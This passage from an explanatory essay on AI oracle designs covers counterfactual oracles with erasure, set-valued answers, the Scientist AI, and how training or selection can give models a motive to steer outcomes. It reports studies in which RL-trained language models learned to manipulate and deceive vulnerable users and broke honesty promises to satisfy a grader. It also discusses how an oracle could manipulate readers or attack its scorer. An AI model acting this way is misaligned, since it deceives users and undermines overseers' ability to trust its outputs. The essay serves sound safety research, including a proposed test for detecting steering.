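| Even-handed set: 0.10 to 0.90 | about 41% |
| The single number 0.9 | 90% |

With Heitzig's oracle, only whoever picks the rule can choose between these answers. The even-handed rule gives the founder nearly twice the chance of success that the least set does, but neither gives her the 90 per cent chance that a confident announcement would produce. A scaffold that treated failure as the harm to avoid would announce 0.9. Heitzig is right that this gives someone power over the founder's future, but the founder might well prefer that to a neutral answer that halves her chance.

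### When the answer is a simple range

The smallest set for the start-up has gaps, which makes it awkward to report. Heitzig's simpler version allows only unbroken ranges. Its answer runs from the baseline to the number people would reach by asking the oracle repeatedly, each time after hearing its previous answer. This result holds under two conditions. Let g(p) be the probability after the oracle announces the single number p. First, g must be continuous and never fall as p rises. Second, announcing a range must never produce an outcome outside the span of outcomes its individual numbers would produce.

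Suppose g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and the baseline is 0.3. Announcing 0.3 leads to 0.35, announcing 0.35 leads to 0.375, and announcing 0.375 leads to 0.3875. The sequence approaches 0.4, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.5p, so the oracle reports the range from 0.3 to 0.4. Announcing any number in this range leads to an outcome between 0.35 and 0.4, which is also in the range.

The lower half of the range, from 0.3 to 0.35, is therefore of little use to a reader. Once people have heard the answer, the probability is at least 0.35. The range extends lower because it has to include the case in which nobody hears the answer.

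The conditions exclude many important forecasts. The start-up example breaks the condition on ranges, because ambiguity pulls the outcome towards 0.4. Warnings that prevent what they forecast break the condition that g never falls. The general method still works for them, but the answer may not help much. In the Covid example, the least set contains just 0 and 1. From this, officials learn that the wave will either certainly come or certainly not, but not which action leads to which result.

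### What each approach gives up

The company from the 2017 experiment, which makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast, illustrates the differences. The range in the table assumes that people react to a range no more extremely than to the numbers in it.

| Approach | Company's profit | Probability of a Covid wave |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 6 | 100% |
| One self-consistent answer | 10.5 | none exists; 50% comes closest |
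| Heitzig's least set | 6 to 10.5 | 0% or 100% |

The counterfactual oracle withholds some of its answers and gives up accuracy about the world in which people read the rest. In return, it is trained on real outcomes for the same question it answers, and the argument for its safety holds however clever the oracle is, as long as the store and the scorer are secure. The Scientist AI doesn't have to withhold answers at random, and it can forecast what will happen after people read them. But the accuracy of those forecasts depends on how well it has learned the effects of answers that nobody gave, and the case for its safety depends on two quantities that nobody can measure.

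Heitzig's oracle gives less precise answers and may require even more information. With probabilities in whole percentages, there are 101 single answers but 5,151 possible ranges, and the predictor might need information about how people would react to each range. Under the conditions for simple ranges, it needs only their reactions to single numbers. A set could also make a guardrail more cautious. If the estimated risk of harm were a range, the scaffold could judge an action by the top of the range and refer doubtful cases to a person.

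An overseer could combine the approaches, because the Scientist AI can forecast what happens if the scaffold publishes nothing. In the epidemic example, it could report that a wave is certain without a warning and won't come if officials impose distancing. That report is more useful than any entry in the table. The overseer could withhold a random share of answers to see whether the forecasts for when nothing is published are accurate. The developers could use those outcomes as a test, or add them to the training data for a later predictor.

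### Progress by December 2026

No one has yet tested any of these proposals on a capable system. Heitzig calculates only small numerical examples. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and they specify what the program that labels the training records must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They propose checking whether the predictor gives the same forecasts when a question is rephrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes a fact from a report of someone's claim.

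In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the Scientist AI at scale. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AI systems. Such a guardrail will be hard to evaluate from its use alone, because blocked actions never have results. Its developers could count the harmful actions it lets through, but to learn how many harmless ones it blocks, they would need to run a sample of the blocked actions in a simulator or another safe setting.

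## Whether trained models acquire a motive to steer outcomes

The arguments for these designs are mostly about incentives. Erasure ensures that a manipulative answer earns an oracle no extra reward, but an oracle trained this way might still try to influence people. Training adjusts a network until it scores well on the training examples, and networks with quite different goals can score equally well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right, although its developers had rewarded it for collecting a coin.

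A system can also fail to exploit an available advantage. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its performance. They call the incentive revealed if the system would learn the behaviour at above-chance rates, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately if it drove away the readers who are hardest to predict, so it has an incentive to do this. If it learns from each click separately, its training does not reflect that effect, and the incentive stays hidden.

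The causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues show which incentives could be present. Whether those incentives stay hidden depends on how developers train and select the system.

### Why ordinary training doesn't reward steering

Let f(p) again be the probability of an event after a forecaster announces p. As p changes, the slope of the expected quadratic score is

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1)

where f′(p) measures how strongly the forecast moves the outcome. The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth. The second is the reward for steering. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, this term pushes any forecast above one half higher still.

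Ordinary supervised training uses only the first term. The trainer takes a recorded outcome y, which is 0 or 1, and adjusts p in proportion to 2(y − p). By then y is a fixed number, so the calculation leaves out any effect p had on it. The average adjustment is proportional to 2(f(p) − p), which is zero when the forecast is self-consistent. If the records are older than the forecaster, its forecasts can't have affected them.

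Oesterheld and colleagues show that training of this kind settles on self-consistent answers under suitable conditions, as the company forecasts did when a network learned from public outcomes. The starting point can determine which answer the training reaches. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60 per cent drifts down to 10, and one that starts above 60 drifts up to 90. The training does not favour either result, though the difference matters greatly to depositors.

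### How far the best-scoring answer can be from the truth

A system that searched for the highest expected score would take both terms into account. Suppose announcing a forecast of p makes the probability of an event 0.49 + 0.3p. The only self-consistent forecast is then 70 per cent.

| Forecast | Chance after the announcement | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | −0.250 |
| 70% | 70% | −0.210 |
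| 85% | 74.5% | −0.201 |
| 100% | 79% | −0.210 |

Ordinary training that started at 50 per cent would move to 70, the self-consistent answer, and stay there. A system that maximised its score would announce 85, which is 15 points from the self-consistent answer and 10.5 points from the truth.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove limits on both distances. Let L be the most that the true probability can move for each point of change in the forecast. With two outcomes and the quadratic score, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most

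L × |p − ½|

and so never more than L/2. In the example this is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, exactly the error in the table. If L is below 1, the distance to the self-consistent answer is at most the same quantity divided by 1 − L, which gives 0.15, again exactly right.

The logarithmic score has a tighter limit of about 0.22L. In the example, the best forecast under this score is about 79 per cent, and the true chance is then about 73 per cent. For rare events, though, even a small error in percentage points can make a forecast several times too high or too low.

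### Routes back to steering

Developers would rarely train a network on how its forecasts change the world, something Hudson did deliberately in the experiments with competing forecasters. But *Joint Scoring Rules* lists several other ways that steering could arise. A model might learn to search, estimating how well each possible answer would score and giving the one with the best estimated score, which in the example would be 85 per cent.

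Reinforcement learning can have the same result without any search inside the model. The system tries various answers, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that standard methods of this type lead to the best-scoring answer instead of the self-consistent one, because each score already reflects the answer's effect on the outcome. This matters in practice because AI companies are greatly expanding their use of reinforcement learning.

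A model can also start to steer when people begin to use it. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained only on historical data. One oracle might predict what will happen once people have read its answer, and another what would happen if it had said nothing. Both fit the past equally well, so the training data can't determine which one the developers get. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it chooses its prediction without considering the prediction's effects. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default. Consequence invariance is a property of the training process and doesn't guarantee a consequence-blind model. Bengio and colleagues' safety bound addresses this gap, but nobody can yet calculate its terms.

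Finally, developers can encourage steering by the way they choose between models.

### The 2020 experiments on selection

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a system can do better by steering outcomes, but the designers don't want it to. In one, a system repeatedly forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best forecast at each step is zero for both. But if the system forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now but makes the next step easier. A system fails the test if it makes such a forecast.

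In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The learning algorithm counted only the current reward, so an agent that passes the test should defect.

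With ordinary training, the systems almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the systems often failed, even though the loss and the rewards had not changed.

Part of the explanation is that selection was based on each copy's performance over a longer period than its own learning algorithm used. But failures occurred even with selection after every step. An agent that cooperates now usually cooperated in the previous round too, so established cooperators earn 0 while established defectors earn −0.5. Selection therefore favours cooperators, even though cooperating lowers the current reward.

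Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes failed for a similar reason without selection. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point the researchers set by hand.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the next learner gets the benefit of any reward it gives up. This reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was small populations with frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

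In a simulated news service, showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent, so a weak system could look harmless even though a stronger version might not be. Context swapping made no significant difference, perhaps because the copies of the service had diverged and needed different recommendations.

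These systems were tiny, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number. The experiments show that selection can reveal a hidden incentive, but they don't show how often this happens in large models.

They also suggest comparing versions of a counterfactual oracle on the same erased questions about the same market. Suppose developers instead run two versions in separate markets for a year and keep the one with the better score on erased answers. If one version's published forecasts calm its market, its later questions become easier, including those whose answers the draw erases. That version could win because of its influence. In a shared market, the calm helps both versions equally and doesn't affect the choice.

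### What erasure requires of the model

The case for erasure assumes that the oracle's goal is limited to the current episode. Rubi and Johannes describe two ways this assumption could be false. An oracle whose goal was the highest total accuracy over its lifetime would benefit from being asked many easy questions quickly. One whose goal was the lowest total error would benefit if people stopped asking questions. Both would answer the training questions just as an oracle with a single-episode goal does.

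Erasure doesn't restrain an oracle with such long-term aims. Suppose a misleading answer loses the oracle 0.04 points if the draw erases it. If people read it, the next 100 questions become easier, which raises the oracle's score on each by 0.001 points. With 1 per cent erasure, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004. The expected gain is 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.001, because the later answers also count only when the draw erases them. The gain is more than twice the loss, and changing the erasure rate would hardly affect that ratio.

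The oracle must also be unable to affect the automatic scorer. This is easier to ensure when the scorer only subtracts one number from another than when it compares long texts.

Third, the oracle must behave the same way in erased and read episodes, which it will if it can't predict whether an episode will be erased. This also gives some protection against bad motives. An oracle that tended to write manipulative answers would also write them in erased episodes, where they would score badly, so training would weaken the tendency.

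### Objections and replies

A reader of *Underspecification of Oracle AI* objected that oracles would obviously care about only one question at a time by default. One of the authors thought this more likely than not, but replied that no training signal pushes towards it and that nobody can currently guarantee it or test for it. Another reader warned that training on human feedback could remove this tendency.

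Rubi and Johannes give a reason for optimism, which is that training may favour honest oracles because their method is simpler. An honest oracle only has to estimate the probabilities and report them, while one that maximises its score must also work out what to report. That argument is plausible for a predictor trained only on records, but much less so for a language model that has already learned to plan through reinforcement learning.

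Even an oracle that cares only about the current question could try to steer outcomes if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose. It might give a slightly worse answer because it expects its copies to do the same, and their combined influence would make every question easier, including its own.

Ordinary use can also undermine the design, because people can undo an erasure by asking the same oracle again in different words or by asking a second oracle. One erasure event could cover all related questions, but someone would have to recognise which ones are related.

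Rubi and Johannes also consider an oracle that predicts a world in which it does not exist. People in that world would still want answers and might build another oracle, whose answers would again affect the outcome. A reader suggested assuming instead that nobody can ever read any oracle's predictions, which would make a second oracle pointless. Training an oracle on this assumption is difficult because no real episode takes place in such a world. Erasure is less thorough, but it produces real outcomes that can be used for training.

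A broader criticism is that the design relies on engineers to outthink a system that may be far more capable than they are, so a single oversight could defeat it. Much of AI safety is open to this criticism, but some approaches try to give the system less reason to work against people. Erasure does this in part, because readers' reactions no longer affect the reward, but it also makes the security of the scorer critical. That tradeoff seems good when the answer is a number, because a short program can do the scoring and is easier to protect than everyone who might read a forecast.

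The oracle might also produce a dangerous message by accident early in training, when people already read most of its answers. This is extremely unlikely if its early answers are random characters, but a language model can write persuasively from the start. The overseer can reduce the risk by not reading any of the oracle's answers until it has a good record on erased questions.

### Evidence from language models

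No published experiments from 2025 or 2026 appear to measure whether language models distort forecasts that affect their own scores. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes the closest case, an experiment on advice that used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. A model's answer could therefore influence the simulated user who scored it, which is the situation that erasure prevents.

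The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. An overseer who checked 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models act on their beliefs about what earns reward. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The models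 were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 points after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce models that pursue reward against their developers' wishes. The results do not show how released models behave after safety training.

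This finding has mixed implications for a counterfactual oracle. A model that wants only the reward for its current answer is the kind the erasure argument assumes. It has nothing to gain from influencing readers, but it does have a reason to attack the scorer. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might instead pursue reward as a means to something else, such as future influence. Giving such a model no reward for answers that people read would not remove its motive to manipulate those people. The researchers' test can't distinguish between the two kinds of model.

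### A test for forecasts

Researchers could test for steering by asking a model the same question under two conditions. In one, they tell it that nobody will read the forecast until the outcome is known. In the other, they tell it that they will publish the forecast immediately. In both, they tell it that the forecast will get a quadratic score. A simulated world would let them set the correct answers in advance. For example, an event could have a 60 per cent chance if nobody reads the forecast and a chance of 0.49 + 0.3p if people read a forecast of p, as in the earlier table.

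| What the model is doing | Forecast if unread | Forecast if read |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what happens if nobody reads the forecast | 60% | 60% |
| Predicting accurately what will happen | 60% | 70% |
| Maximising its expected score | 60% | 85% |

An honest forecaster should move from 60 to 70 per cent between the two conditions, so only a forecast beyond 70 would be evidence of steering. The researchers should also ask the model what would happen if somebody else announced 85 per cent. A model that correctly answers 74.5 but still announces 85 itself is not simply misunderstanding the question.

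A mirror-image question would help distinguish steering from optimism. Suppose the event has a 40 per cent chance if nobody reads the forecast and a probability of 0.21 + 0.3p if someone does, where p is the forecast. The self-consistent forecast is then 30 per cent, and the best-scoring one is 15 per cent. An optimistic model would forecast too high on both questions, while a model that steers outcomes to improve its score would move towards the nearer extreme, 0 or 100, on each. If forecasts typically varied by 20 points, 50 questions of each type would estimate the average to within about 6 points, enough to distinguish 70 from 85.

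A third condition, in which people read the forecast but nobody scores it, would help identify the model's motive. If the model exaggerates only when it expects a score, it is probably pursuing the score. If it pushes towards the same outcome whether or not it expects a score, it may prefer that outcome for its own sake.

Models may recognise such a question as a test. Højmark and colleagues found that some models treated a stated grader preference as a trap and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. The team therefore changed the models' beliefs through training documents instead of the prompt. Researchers could do the same here by training one copy on documents saying that its forecasts stay sealed and another on documents saying that newspapers print them.

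A model could pass this test and still steer across episodes. To check for that, researchers could give it a series of questions in which one inaccurate forecast makes all the later ones easier. This would extend the first test by Krueger and colleagues, in which the benefit lasted only one step. If the early forecast becomes less accurate as the series gets longer, the model's answers probably depend on more than the current question.
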